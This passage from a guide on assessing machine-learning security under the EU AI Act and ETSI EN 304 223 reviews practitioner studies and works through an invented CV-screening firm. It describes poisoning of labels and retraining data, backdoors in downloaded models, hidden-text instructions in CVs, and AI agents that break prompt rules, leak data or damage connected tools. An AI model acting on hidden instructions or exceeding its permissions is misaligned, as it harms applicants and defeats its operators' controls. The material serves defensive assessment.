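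The survey probably overstates how much practitioners know. Nine of the people the researchers contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they didn't know enough, had no experience of the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. Among those who took part, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 29% reported knowledge of ML security. Some of the same researchers later surveyed more than 250 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), but Europe was again overrepresented.

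In a study of 12 people, Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The researchers ran six statistical tests. Under a common correction for multiple tests, a result would need a *p*-value below about 0.008, and the two for security were 0.017 and 0.035. The paper's text and table also contradict each other on whether education or work experience in privacy mattered. The finding is plausible and would mean that a team of data scientists needs outside help to think about attackers, but it is best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

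### Shared models and AI agents

Trust in suppliers has persisted since the Microsoft interviews, and a reassuring word can increase it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents saw short pieces of code for opening a downloaded model and rated how comfortable they would feel running each one. The researchers didn't reveal that the survey was about security, so respondents had less reason to give the answer a security researcher would want.

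Two of the code samples differed only in whether a setting called "safe mode" was on. With it off, 44 of the 53 respondents worried that the model file could run malicious code on their computer. With it on, only eight did, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Some of this change was reasonable, because the setting blocks one known danger. But the researchers had found ways to bypass it, so respondents were less worried than they should have been.

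Expertise seems to have helped. Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried when safe mode was on, compared with four of the other 44 respondents. But most of the specialists accepted the label. An assessor who asks how a firm checks the models it downloads should therefore not accept the name of a setting as an answer. A scan by the hosting service isn't enough either, though 39 of the 53 respondents said a hub with such safeguards would make them more comfortable.

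AI agents, which use tools and carry out several steps towards a goal on their own, raise questions that the older studies didn't cover. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Fourteen raised the risk that an agent would leak confidential or personal information, and ten raised the risk of harm to the tools and other resources it can reach. Three mentioned attackers gaining access to the agent or its parts. Developers who didn't mention a risk in the interview may still have understood it.

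Many of the developers wrote their rules for the agent into its prompt, including rules on what information it could share. Eight were concerned that the agent might break such rules, and one said these constraints were "not really constraints". Nine had also restricted which data or tools the agent could use. An assessor needs to distinguish prompt rules from access restrictions. If the screening tool has permission to delete records, it doesn't meet ETSI's requirement that a system be granted only the permissions it needs, even if its prompt includes a rule against deleting them.

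Fifteen of the 35 also said they had limited responsibility for risks from parts that other teams had built, or for risks outside what they saw as their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that was "not a priority for them". The 15 in 35 isn't comparable with the four in 15 from the earlier interviews, because Lee and colleagues asked about risks of every kind, including unreliable answers.

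Nine developers said the field was too new to have established practices or guidance. They all worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and the researchers had deliberately recruited people with experience dealing with such risks. Developers at a small start-up may well have less support.

### What practitioners know about the AI Act

Regulation influences what developers work on. In the IBM interviews, 11 of the 35 participants considered the consequences of breaking laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act when they ranked risks. In the older European interviews, several participants brought up the GDPR before anyone had asked about privacy, and one said it meant the company could not ignore security. However, the GDPR focuses on personal data, so it is less likely to make an engineer think about a CV written to fool the model.

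*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often mention EU regulations. It covers topics such as fairness and transparency, and practitioners who are aware of those may not be aware of poisoning.

Developers who know that a law exists may also struggle to apply it. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the EU AI Act's terms. The study examines online tools meant to show developers which obligations apply to them. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 professionals, including 11 who worked on projects that the Act affects and five who worked in high-risk contexts. Professionals like these have probably heard of Article 15,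 but they could easily assume that its list of attacks is complete, or that it covers only the model.

How companies divide the work can make this worse. One IBM developer described regulatory matters as "not really my concern" and left them to the organisation. If the lawyers leave the technical details to the developers, the company may never compare the wording of a requirement with its actual pipeline. In the screening firm, a lawyer who reads "pretrained components" in Article 15 may not know that the product began as a model an engineer downloaded, and that engineer may never have read the article.

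### Article 4 of the AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to *ensure* that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

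The lawmakers explain in a recital that strict obligations didn't suit every company and added a burden, particularly for smaller ones. That concern is fair, but Bieringer and colleagues also found engineers at small companies who hadn't considered attacks on their models.

Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The measures must take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, as well as the context in which they will use the system and the people they will use it on. The article doesn't mention security. The screening firm could run a course on bias and the sensible use of chatbots, leave out poisoning and evasion, and still have a good argument that it had complied.

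It is also unclear which workers in the development pipeline the duty covers. It applies to a company's staff and any "other persons" who operate or use AI systems for the company. The recital refers to "their staff and of other persons", and the second "of" suggests that the words about operation and use limit only the outsiders. On that reading, the duty covers the company's own engineers, including those who only train models, but probably not the contractor's labellers, because labelling is neither operating nor using the system.

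An assessor can check whether a company has taken any measures, for example by asking for course materials and attendance records. Article 4 gives no basis for failing a company because its engineers can't explain what poisoning is. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it, has to adopt recommendations with common objectives for the Commission and member states. Either document could mention security, but Article 4 still wouldn't guarantee that engineers understand it.

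### ETSI's training requirements

Principle 1 of EN 304 223, the voluntary standard from ETSI, is much more specific. Four of its five provisions are requirements:

- its cybersecurity training must include AI security content, which it must regularly review and update (5.1.1-1);
- the AI security training must suit each person's role and responsibilities (5.1.1-1.1);
- all staff must keep up with the latest AI-related threats and, where available, proposed mitigations (5.1.1-2);
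- developers must receive training in secure coding and system design specific to AI (5.1.1-2.2).

The fifth, 5.1.1-2.1, only recommends spreading updates through several channels, such as newsletters and security bulletins.

The requirement to fit training to people's roles is the most useful one for correcting the misunderstandings in these studies. At the screening firm, a data engineer needs to know how flipped labels and edited web pages can change a model. Whoever manages the cloud account needs to know that training machines hold model weights and job applications worth stealing. A recruiter at a customer needs to recognise a suspicious ranking, but the customer is required to train its recruiters only if it has also accepted the standard.

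The provisions don't name the attacks that training must cover. A company might try to meet 5.1.1-2 with bulletins about deepfake phone calls, which are an AI-related threat but don't attack the company's own models. The duty to train developers is harder to avoid because it focuses on vulnerabilities in "AI algorithms, models, and associated software". That list covers both kinds of security, though it doesn't mention data.

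As with Article 4, an assessor can easily check that the training took place, but its effect is harder to judge. The standard sets no test for staff to pass. An assessor could ask a few people in different roles to explain, without notes, how someone might interfere with their part of the pipeline. If a data engineer talks only about passwords, the training hasn't suited that role.

### Whether such training works

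The evidence from these studies is weak. Kakkad and colleagues come closest to a test. They gave 15 students two 15-minute exercises modeled on "capture the flag" contests, where players solve security puzzles to reveal a hidden code. In the harder exercise, students had to feed malicious sentences to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a popular cookie, which is a small poisoning attack.

The students answered the same questions before and after. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and they rated such contests more highly as a way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning didn't change, and they agreed slightly less that the contests were a good way to learn about security.

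These are changes in opinion recorded within about an hour, so they don't show whether the students could find a poisoned record in real data or would remember the lesson a year later. The researchers had also advertised for security or contest enthusiasts, and ten of the 15 students specialised in information security while only two worked on AI. Machine learning engineers with no interest in security, who seem to need the training most, were hardly represented.

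Indirect evidence on whether education changes how practitioners see ML security is mixed. In the survey of 139 practitioners, those who reported more knowledge of ML security were more concerned about individual attacks, but people who were already worried may have chosen to study the subject. The 15 European interviews showed no strong link between education and understanding, though some participants said afterwards that the conversation had made them more aware.

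A company can learn more about its own staff training by testing it than by reading these studies. The screening firm could train half of its label reviewers, add 100 altered labels to a copy of the data, and compare how many each half finds. If the trained reviewers find 40 and the others find 38, the course has probably not taught them to recognise poisoning.

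## A worked assessment of an applicant-screening system

Suppose that in December 2026 a large retail chain asks for a security assessment of the invented screening service before renewing its contract. The contract already requires the firm to conform to ETSI's EN 304 223. The GDPR also applies now, wherever the firm keeps applicants' personal data. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. The firm plans to launch a redesigned version in 2028, so it can't rely on the concession for systems already on the market. With 30 staff and a turnover of €4 million, the firm is too small to fall under NIS2.

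The assessor draws the data flows, names an owner for each component, lists the requirements that apply to it, decides what evidence would satisfy them, and records what remains uncovered.

### Drawing the data flows

If the drawing omits a component, the rest of the assessment will probably omit it too. At this firm there are six flows:

1. Customers send past applications to the firm. The labelling contractor adds labels and returns them.
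2. Engineers download the base model and software libraries to the training cluster.
3. The cluster produces new weights every quarter, and an engineer copies them to the serving machines.
4. New CVs arrive from employers' recruitment software through an API. The service extracts the text, adds a system prompt and returns a ranking.
5. When a recruiter approves a candidate, the service sends an invitation through an email provider.
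6. Employers report whom they interviewed and hired, and these outcomes join the next quarter's training data.

Using a published diagram here could be a mistake. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank, and their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes a five-stage pipeline, from extracting a CV's text to the recruiter's final decision. Training isn't one of the stages because their system uses another company's model without fine-tuning it. Their diagram would suit the screening firm's competitor, which does the same, but it leaves out the labelling contractor, the training cluster and the hiring outcomes that come back.

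Engineers also tend to draw the system they designed, which may differ from the one they run. To check the drawing, the assessor can pick one ranking from last month and trace it back to the account that requested it, the model version, the training file, one label in that file, and the person who wrote the label. If the assessor can't trace one of these, the firm is missing a record of it.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, audited AI recruitment tools and reported in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that providers' impact assessments often lacked a detailed map of data flows.

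### Owners and evidence

Each component needs an owner inside the firm, even if a supplier does the work. The contractor's staff write the labels, but the firm's head of data should own them, with the authority to reject a batch or stop a training run. The head of data can't control the labels without knowing which of the contractor's staff can edit them. The assessor can ask each owner what they would switch off if somebody compromised their component.

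*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides evidence into controls, such as procedures and records, and tests of how a system behaves. A component usually needs both. For example, a list of people who can change labels is a control, and planting false labels to see whether the firm finds them is a test.

Buscemi and colleagues' guide to verifying the Act's requirements, though, lists only red teaming as a method for checking robustness to attacks, and directs it at the firm's processes and the final product rather than at the data or the model. They don't claim that their list is exhaustive, and they do recommend tracking how data changes. But that recommendation appears under privacy and data governance, so an assessor who read only the entry on attacks would miss it.

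Punzi and colleagues' toolkit is much more detailed. It has 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and the technical file, 21 of them on the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. They cover white text hidden in CVs, the authentication of updates to pretrained models, and reassessment after retraining. Another question, on robustness, is how the provider prevents poisoning by "authorized or unauthorized personnel". That includes the dishonest labeller, whom Article 15's wording arguably doesn't cover. However, the question is listed under systems that continue to learn after launch, so a firm might skip it if it doesn't think quarterly retraining counts as continued learning.

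The toolkit is a good source of questions, but they have no pass marks, so the assessor has to decide what a sufficient answer is. Punzi and colleagues leave testing the toolkit with users to future work.

### The seven components

In the table, "Act" means the AI Act's high-risk rules and "contract" means EN 304 223. Each component's level is the highest that any of these rules reaches for it. The level applies to the rule, not to the firm's performance.

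| Component | Owner | Level and requirement | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Head of data | Binding. Act: measures against poisoning. Contract: check and sanitise data | A record of who changed each label; the share of planted false labels that the firm's checks find | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
| Pretrained models and third-party software | Machine learning lead | Checkable for one step. Contract: re-run evaluations before use. Act: measures against model poisoning | A hash that matches the one on the developer's own site; dated evaluation results; a list of libraries and versions | A backdoor whose trigger no evaluation contains |
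| Training code and infrastructure | Platform engineer | Checkable in part. Contract: keep private training data out of the serving environment. Act: describe the computing resources | A search of the serving machines that finds no past applications; a current list of who can log in to the cluster | Changes to training code that nobody reviews |
| Trained model | Machine learning lead | Checkable against the firm's own threshold. Act: test against thresholds set in advance. Contract: security-test every release | A report on the exact weights now in service, with a threshold that predates the test | Attacks that the testers didn't try; any pass mark set by an outsider |
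| Serving infrastructure and interfaces | Platform engineer | Binding. Act: resist outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Contract: control attacks through the API | A penetration test; an exercise in which testers spread copying queries over many accounts | Slow copying through genuine customer accounts |
| Prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools | Product manager | Checkable. Contract: grant only the permissions that functions need. Act: measures against inputs that make the model err | Permissions matched to functions; a failed attempt to delete a test record; results for CVs with hidden text | Misuse of a permission that the system does need, such as sending invitations |
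| Monitoring, logs and retraining | Operations manager | Checkable for logs. Act: keep them for six months; measures against poisoning of new training data. Contract: log system and user actions | Ten past rankings traced to accounts; checks on hiring outcomes, dated before the training run | False outcomes from a genuine recruiter; alteration of the logs |

Five of the seven components reach the highest level, but that result looks better than it is because some of the checks are narrow. For the pretrained model, the only checkable part is whether the firm re-ran the evaluations, and for monitoring, it is how long the firm keeps its logs. Data and labels are open to more outsiders than most of the other components, yet no rule supplies a checkable criterion for them. The retail chain can fill that gap by specifying in the renewed contract what share of planted false labels the firm must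 find.

The firm should also treat the entries in the last column as potentially harmful. Article 9 will require it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide whether to reduce or accept the risk for each entry, and sign the decision.

### A security file with most of the pipeline missing

Now suppose that the firm responds to the retail chain with the following file, which is invented:

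- an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from March 2026, covering the Lyon office and the production cloud;
- a penetration test of the interface from June, which found two flaws that the firm has since fixed;
- a robustness score of 94% for the model, measured in February.

All three documents are genuine and useful, and many buyers would probably accept them. The providers the ICO audited had similar strengths, including encryption, firewalls, patching, separate test environments, and independent line-by-line review of changes to AI code.

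Checked against the table, the certificate and the penetration test are evidence for the serving infrastructure. The certificate may also be evidence that logs and weights stored in the production cloud are protected, and the score is some evidence about the trained model. But the file contains no evidence about data and labels, the pretrained model and libraries, the training infrastructure, the email tool's permissions, or the checks before retraining.

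An assessor could notice this without much technical work. The quickest way is to search the file for "contractor", "base model", "cluster" and "retraining", which all appear in the data-flow drawing. The firm's invoices also help, because the accounts department records every supplier it pays, including the ones engineers forget to mention. Here the cloud bill lists a production account and a research account. The firm rents its training processors through the research account, which is outside the certificate's scope.

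The February score is also out of date, because the firm retrains in January, April, July and October and has replaced the model three times since the test. The hash in the test report won't match the weights in service. The contract requires security testing of every release, so the firm is already in breach unless it has tested the later versions and left the results out of the file.

The assessor should also ask what the 94% measures. Suppose the testers altered 500 CVs and counted how many kept roughly the same rank. They put random typing errors in 480 of them and hidden instructions in the other 20. If 470 of the CVs with typing errors kept their rank and none of those with hidden instructions did, the score is

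470 / 500 = 94%

The model could therefore fail every deliberate attack in the test and still get this score. A separate result for each kind of alteration would show this failure.

What the penetration test covered depends on what the customer asked the testers to attempt. Testers of an ordinary web interface look for ways past the login or into the database. They may never have submitted a CV with hidden text or tried to copy the model through queries.

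The assessor should record "no evidence supplied" for the missing components, because the firm may have good checks that nobody thought to include. If the firm still supplies no evidence after a direct request, the assessor can report a gap.

### Four misunderstandings and the duties they could leave unmet

The people who compile such a file may be honest. The file matches beliefs that practitioners have expressed in interviews and surveys. Any link between those beliefs and unmet duties is an inference, because the studies recorded what people thought, not whether their companies broke any rule.

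Enforcement of Article 15 can't yet provide evidence about hiring tools, since none has to comply before December 2027. The closest evidence comes from the ICO, whose auditors examined developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 and made 296 recommendations. The providers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. But the audits were consensual, assessed compliance with UK data protection law and excluded tools using generative AI. The audits can show how such companies manage access, contracts and human review, but not how often the companies fail to meet duties on poisoning or evasion.

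A firm that treats access control as the answer to poisoning will probably restrict who can open the training data and stop there. This doesn't prevent poisoning by people who are allowed to supply data, such as the labellers and the employers who report hiring outcomes. The firm would then lack the measures to detect and respond to poisoning that Article 15 requires where appropriate, and the data checks that its contract requires. Access control may not work well even against misuse of access, since some of the audited providers automatically logged what users did but didn't meaningfully review the logs. An assessor can ask the head of data to describe the last suspicious label the firm found and how the firm found it.

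**The firm might assume that the cloud company or the client is responsible for security.** Some audited providers tried to pass all responsibility for data protection compliance to the recruiters using their tools, usually under vague contracts. A vendor could easily make the same mistake with security. If the firm waits for an employer or the cloud company to secure the training cluster, the cluster may lack proper access control, even though the firm's contract requires it to evaluate and secure the cluster. The firm may also fail to make the written agreements with suppliers that Article 25(4) will require.

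Counting human review or retraining as a defence without testing it is a mistake. The ICO found that where human review was informal, staff typically had no training in it and didn't review consistently or thoroughly. One provider of a candidate search tool relied on recruiters to report bad matches, but hadn't made this clear to them or given them a way to do it.

Human review of a shortlist may catch unfair promotion, but it offers almost no defence against unfair rejection. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. The recruiter may catch an applicant who used hidden text to get into the top 20. But if a poisoned model moves a strong applicant from 15th place to 150th, the recruiter will never open that CV.

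Retraining has a similar weakness, because the next version will learn from the same false labels unless somebody removes them. A firm that relies on either measure without testing it could fail to meet the testing requirement in Article 9. To test human review, the firm could run a trial in which it lowers the rank of ten strong applicants and counts how many the reviewers recover.

**Testing only the model misses attacks through the retraining loop.** A staffing agency that uses the screening service could report all its candidates as successful hires, whether or not they were. It would need only its genuine account and no technical skill. At the next retraining, the model would learn to prefer CVs written in the agency's house style. A test from the previous quarter couldn't reveal this, because the model had not yet learned from the false reports.

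The firm would have neglected poisoning of new training data, which Article 15 covers. It might also have neglected feedback loops, if quarterly retraining counts as continuing to learn. If it released the new version without a security test, it would also have broken its contract. The firm could limit the damage from poisoned data by capping the share of outcomes that one account can contribute. An assessor can test the defence by submitting false outcomes to a copy of the pipeline and checking whether a person or software stops them before training.

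### Choices an assessor has to justify

Every component has a supplier, and most suppliers have suppliers of their own, so the assessor has to stop somewhere. A reasonable rule is to continue upstream as long as the findings could change what the firm does. At the contractor, it is worth going as far as the individual labellers, because the firm can demand signed changes or reject one person's work. There is less reason to pursue the base model's training data, because the developer is unlikely to hand over trillions of tokens and the firm couldn't inspect them anyway.

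The law also limits the information a firm is entitled to. Punzi and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models must give the firms building on them only part of the documentation they must give the authorities. The fuller version includes a detailed description of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. Written agreements under Article 25(4) could fill some of this gap, but the AI Office had not published the Act's voluntary model terms when Punzi and colleagues wrote. The assessor can reasonably stop at the developer's published documents and the hash, provided the firm then tests the model for the behaviour that would most harm applicants. The report should record where the assessor stopped and why.

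How far the assessor can rely on a supplier's statement depends on how much harm it could do if false and whether anyone independent has checked it. The assessor can accept a current certificate for the locks and guards at the cloud company's data centre, because an outside auditor has examined them and the firm has no practical way to do so. The contractor's assurance that its labels are accurate deserves less trust, since the firm can test the labels itself and errors directly affect applicants. A developer's certificate that covers only known poisoned data deserves even less trust.

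The retail chain faces the same question about the screening firm. The ICO advises recruiters to obtain evidence that a provider's controls are in place and to repeat the check throughout the contract. One provider it audited had an outside company carry out 20 to 25 security assessments a year. A customer could sensibly rely on summaries of those assessments if they covered the training side.

The remaining choice is which changes should reopen the assessment. The AI Act's threshold of a substantial modification is too high for this purpose. The toolkit's examples treat a new version of the underlying language model as a potentially substantial modification, and tuning settings within approved ranges as a minor one. By contrast, NIST's January outline for predictive AI warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It would extend the analysis of a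 change's impact to software libraries and the data pipeline. Some changes affect security without touching the software. If the firm hires a new labelling contractor, for example, a different group of people can poison the system's data, even though its purpose and code stay the same.

| Change | Components to reassess |
|---|---|
| Routine quarterly retraining | Trained model; retraining data |
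| New labelling contractor | Data and labels |
| New version of the base model | Pretrained models; trained model; prompts and tools |
| New tool or wider permission | Prompts and tools |
| New source of hiring outcomes | Data and labels; retraining |
| Move to another cloud account | Training infrastructure; serving infrastructure; logs |

After routine retraining, the firm can usually repeat the same tests on the new version and file the results. After the other changes, it needs to recheck the owners and evidence, because the earlier tests may no longer cover the right people or machines.

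A list of triggers works only if somebody reports the changes. One provider in the ICO's audits had not reviewed its impact assessments since 2019, although its tool had changed significantly several times. The assessment should therefore also have an expiry date. For a system that is retrained every quarter, an assessor could probably defend twelve months at most.
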